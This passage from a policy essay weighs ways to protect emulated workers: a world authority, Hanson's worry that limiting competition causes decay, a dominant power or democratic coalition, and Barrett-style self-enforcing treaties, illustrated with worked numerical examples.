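80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives some reasons to doubt that stable totalitarianism would arise. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, which the article calls "a tall order". But a world authority set up to protect workers would already dominate much of the world, and whoever captured it would also control its inspectors.

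The Cato Institute makes the related argument that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" against it. An emulation could leave a bad jurisdiction more easily than any human, since she can travel as a file if her owner or government lets her. This ease of movement is an important safeguard for workers, but it also lets employers escape good laws. A world authority would prevent both workers and employers from escaping its laws by moving.

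Hughes accepts that governments are dangerous but thinks their absence is dangerous too. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), he blamed a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophic risks for their neglect of the second danger. Neither he nor Caplan shows which danger is greater for emulated workers. That depends partly on how powerful the authority would have to be. An office that checks whether employers have paid into retirement funds would be far less useful to a tyrant than one with access to every computer.

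### Would limits on competition cause decay?

Hanson objects to a world authority for almost the opposite of Bostrom's reason. In recent posts he argues that competition between cultures keeps them healthy, and that the modern world has too little of it. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into something close to a single world culture, which changes quickly and rarely faces a test of survival. He expects it to drift into habits that cannot sustain it, and cites falling birth rates. He argues that digital minds that copied themselves freely would restore strong selection, so strict limits on their reproduction would prolong the drift.

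Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* observes that software, legal codes, firms and empires tend to become more rigid as they age, while industries with many competing firms keep improving. A world government might decay like an old firm, with no younger rival to replace it. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* instead considers a very capable world government with the wrong goal. If it aimed to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while civilization comfortably shrank toward extinction.

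Hanson and Bostrom agree that competition would change emulations a great deal, but disagree about whether the result would be good. Hanson calls a culture adaptive if it sustains and spreads itself, and a clan that never rests could do that very well. His argument therefore does not show that the surviving workers would have lives that they or anybody else would choose.

Hanson's evidence bears more on some protections than on others. A limit on copying weakens selection directly, whereas a world law requiring employers to archive workers instead of deleting them would leave clans free to compete on skill, price and almost everything else. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough, but leaves the question open. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects more capable governments to make some places much healthier and others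 much worse. That is tolerable if there are many places, but there would be only one try under a world government.

### A leading power or a dominant coalition

Assadi names three conditions under which competition need not decide the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a defensive advantage large enough that a group can ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life on remote islands long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because nobody could reach them. An emulation city that nobody could conquer might similarly keep its protections for workers, but those workers would make up a shrinking share of all emulated workers as the rest of the world outgrew the city.

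One power with a big lead could go further and use the lead to get others to adopt its protections. If it is L times as large as its nearest rival, and its protections slow its growth by a share c, the rival catches up after log₂(L)/c of the rival's doublings. With a tenfold lead and a rival that doubles every month, the rival would catch up in about eleven months under the cycles rule, but would need more than 27 years if the leader's protections slowed its growth by only 1 percent. For comparison, Britain, the leading naval power of its day, needed sixty years to end other countries' slave trades.

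But a country might have become the leader by refusing the protections. If so, it would have the power to impose them on everyone but little desire to. A country that led because it was the first to emulate a brain would be more likely to impose them, provided it adopted them itself before its employers became powerful enough to prevent it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a coalition should govern itself if it might accidentally become a world government. It concerns the first project to build human-level AI, but much of it would apply to a group of countries that controlled emulation. It favors a coalition of democracies over a single government, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. It also recommends making the arrangements explicitly temporary and giving outsiders large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, since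 they might otherwise attack the coalition or steal its technology.

It also recommends giving each member a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control, and a country of emulations could double its electorate within hours. But fixed shares become less representative as populations change. Emulated workers might soon outnumber humans a thousand to one and still have only the share the founders gave them, possibly none. The paper acknowledges that digital minds would be unrepresented in either a coalition of democracies or a democracy of all humans, so a coalition, like voters who now do little to protect hens, might not reliably protect emulated workers.

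### Treaties that nobody can enforce from above

Countries that reject a common authority can still sign a treaty, but no court can make them keep it. The economist Scott Barrett analyzed this problem for environmental agreements in 1994. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple example with invented numbers, twenty equal jurisdictions are considering a protection for emulated workers. Each time one adopts it, the people of each jurisdiction together value the improvement at 1 unit, and the adopter pays a cost of 3.5. A jurisdiction acting alone would lose 2.5, so none adopts it. If all twenty adopted it, each would gain 20 − 3.5, or 16.5.

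Each member of a four-member treaty gains 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose more than they gained by adopting and would abandon the treaty, so the one that left would lose its 0.5. All four therefore stay. A fifth member would gain 1.5 by staying, but if it left, the other four would keep the treaty and it would gain 4 without bearing the cost of adoption, so the treaty stops at four members. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b, where c is the cost to an adopter and b is the value each jurisdiction places on one adoption.

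| Cost to each adopter | Gain from leaving a treaty that carries on | Members of the self-enforcing treaty | Gain to each if all 20 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | All 20, with no treaty needed | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 9.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 19.5 | 18.5 | 20 | 0.5 |

As the gain from leaving a treaty rises, the treaty needs more members before it benefits any of them, and full cooperation brings smaller gains. Barrett's discouraging conclusion was that treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them. The first row is the exception, because a jurisdiction needs no treaty to adopt a protection that costs it less than its own people think it is worth.

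Emulated labor would be a harder case than pollution in one respect. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting emissions, but a country that leaves a labor treaty can also take work from the remaining members, and the more members there are, the more work it can take. The model also assumes that people care how emulations are treated abroad. If they don't, b falls to almost nothing and the treaty soon needs more members than there are countries.

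Barrett later showed that trade restrictions can improve the result. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. Suppose that in the example an outsider loses half a unit for each member that refuses to trade with it. At a cost of 3.5, once six jurisdictions have joined, every other jurisdiction does better by joining. The treaty could therefore be written to take effect only when six have signed. At a cost of 9.5, the threshold rises to eighteen of the twenty, so three holdouts could keep the treaty from taking effect. Members would also have to carry out the threat, even though losing an outsider's cheap labor would hurt their own customers.

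Assadi describes another proposal, by Jon Hovi and others, that countries joining a climate treaty hand over a large deposit in advance and lose it if they cheat. The same could be done for emulated workers, and cryptographic escrow might eventually remove the need for a trusted banker. The deposit must be worth more than the advantage of leaving. Suppose it is invested in economies that follow the rule, and a deserter's economy could double every month for two years while theirs grew more slowly. To keep members from abandoning the cycles rule, each would need a deposit worth 146 times its own economy, which is impossible. The deposit would be 18 percent of a member's economy for a protection that slows growth by 1 percent, and about 2 percent for a fund that retires long-career workers at human speed.

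A quick response would reduce these sums. If the other members could end a deserter's advantage within a month by cutting it off from their markets and chip supplies, a deposit of 23 percent would be enough even for the cycles rule. To do that, governments would have to detect the breach, agree that it had happened and act within thirty days, which human diplomats have rarely managed.
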